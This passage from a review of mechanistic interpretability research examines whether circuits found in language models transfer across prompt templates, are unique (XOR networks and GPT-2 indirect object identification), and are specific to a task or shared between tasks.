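| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These results agree with Makou and colleagues' on the most similar task, completing a repeated sequence, which is a form of copying. Every pair transferred both ways on that task, but only 3 of 21 pairs did on IOI. Overlap did not predict transfer well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

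One-way failures have more than one explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The model may use a different mechanism for later positions, or it may use the same mechanism with some additional edges that first-object prompts don't require, so a search on those prompts would leave them out. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but each circuit contained only 5% of the model's edges, so missing edges could also explain those failures.

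Finding a single circuit that is faithful to every variant wouldn't prove that the model uses one mechanism. When the researchers searched on an equal mixture of addition and box prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both of these circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

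To address this, the researchers group prompts with similar edge scores, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

The templates whose circuits barely overlap would make the best test of whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. A researcher could:

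1. Repeat the search within each template to find out how much overlap to expect from repetition alone.
2. Test each circuit on the other template at several sizes, ablating individual edges. (Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Makou and colleagues' study, which would hide most differences.)
3. Add each template's own edges to the shared ones and measure the gain on both templates.
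4. Ablate each circuit in the full model and measure the damage on both templates.

If the model uses one mechanism, the circuits should transfer between templates once they are large enough, and each template's edges should help performance on both. If it uses two, transfer should fail in both directions even for large circuits, and ablating one circuit should mainly reduce performance on its own template. High overlap wouldn't establish a single mechanism because, as Makou and colleagues point out, Franco found that the same IOI head can carry different signals in different templates.

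### Whether another circuit would do as well

A circuit is unique if no other circuit passes the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to circuits in networks small enough to check every candidate. Its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

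"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tested two ways of explaining a network that computes XOR. The first started from the network, listing every circuit that computes XOR by itself and then looking for logic gates that could describe its neurons. The second started from an algorithm, proposing a set of gates and then looking for neurons that matched it perfectly under interchange interventions. Neither approach gave a unique explanation. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and the same circuit could have several valid descriptions. The paper tested only two algorithms, but both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

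An invented neuron shows how one set of activations can support two descriptions:

| Inputs | Activation | Counted as 1 if above 0.3 | Counted as 1 if above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with a threshold of 0.3 and AND with a threshold of 0.7. A description of the whole circuit must also be consistent, meaning that the gates assigned to early neurons produce the values assigned to later ones. Méloux and colleagues required this consistency and still found more than one valid description.

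In a 2026 exercise, researchers enumerated every subcircuit of a similarly small XOR network and looked for further tests to distinguish between the perfect ones. Neither noisy inputs nor inputs far outside the usual range singled out one circuit. In a version of the network trained without noise, one circuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on unusual ones. Swapping activations between clean and contrast inputs was more useful. Several circuits had perfect scores when the researchers swapped the circuit's own activations, but one set of neurons scored highest when they swapped everything outside the circuit. Different sets of edges between those neurons tied, so the tests identified the neurons but not the edges.

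These networks differ from language models in two ways that have opposite effects on how many circuits can fit a task. XOR has only four ordinary inputs, so very different circuits can easily agree on all of them, while a circuit for IOI has to work on thousands of prompts. But a language model also has far more candidate circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which gives 2^32,491 possible sets of edges.

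Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 aren't unique by the usual standards. They used gradient descent to choose a small set of edges that could perform the task with all other edges set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the right name scored higher than the other name.

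| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 0.041. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. The researchers then found 20 circuits for the task, and also one with only three edges.

This is much stronger evidence than the XOR networks provided that a language model can contain several circuits for one task. It doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both A and B, because a search by gradient descent can produce a computation that the full model doesn't use, as happened with the circuits for meaningless answers in weight-sparse models. This is a serious possibility for the three-edge circuit, which has hardly any room for the steps that Wang and colleagues traced.

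The last column is also hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Removing A deletes only 96 of B's edges, yet the remaining model performs no better than chance. Either B needs some of those 96 shared edges, or other edges interfere with it. In both cases, B doesn't work as a backup for A.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches may return different circuits. The search may be noisy, several small circuits may pass the same test, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support only the first two. To establish the third, researchers would have to ablate several circuits in the full model, separately and together.

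How much a circuit's uniqueness matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers who want to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any circuit that lets them do so. Someone who claims to know which algorithm the model runs needs evidence against the other algorithms that fit.

### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

A circuit is specific to a task if ablating it damages that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. Li and Subramani tested this in five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They found the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

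They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's own circuit that the task's circuit covers. For specificity, they calculated a gap:

gap for task A = accuracy lost on A after ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A after ablating each other task's circuit

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
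| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts, but under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy on IOI. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

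The larger circuits are not very specific, partly because their components are large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% for a prompt is about 23 of them. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the Gemma circuits, and the model has only 26 such blocks, so circuits for any two tasks had to share many of them. Two tasks could still use different neurons within the same block, since each block has thousands.

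The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a RelP circuit for IOI could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the tasks.

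This disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong. A task may have several faithful circuits, and the two methods did about equally well on MIB's tasks in Llama-3.1. On Makou and colleagues' copying task, however, ACDC's circuits in the larger models kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG scores edges independently, and Makou and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit.

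### Shared machinery

A circuit that isn't specific to one task may still be a correct description of the model. Li and Subramani point out that training may favour general operations, such as looking up an item in the context, that the model can use for many tasks. In that case, circuits for different tasks should overlap, and the shared part would be worth studying for its own sake.

Earlier studies had found such overlap between related tasks and explained it in this way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium share 78% of their attention heads, according to Li and Subramani. Lan, Torr and Barez found a shared sub-circuit for continuing related kinds of sequence, such as numerals, number words and months. Mondorf, Wold and Plank found that circuits for similar text-editing operations overlap, and that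 researchers can combine them to represent more complex operations.

Li and Subramani object that these studies didn't check whether every task needed the shared components. Two tasks might share a component because they use the same algorithm, or because the model can't do anything without it. To separate these cases, Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts and ablated the parts separately. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts mostly damaged other tasks as much as their own, or did little damage to any task. For addition, however, ablating the exclusive part removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This shows that components specific to one task exist and that this method can find them.

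In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose functions Li and Subramani did not analyse, and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which suggests a general housekeeping role. The other two attended to the tokens that mattered for each task. They are better candidates for reusable computation, though attention patterns alone don't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to.

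The same kind of ablation could test the older findings. If the heads common to IOI and the coloured-objects task carry out a particular algorithm, ablating them should reduce performance on both tasks but leave addition largely intact. If performance on addition falls as much, the 78% overlap is not evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm.
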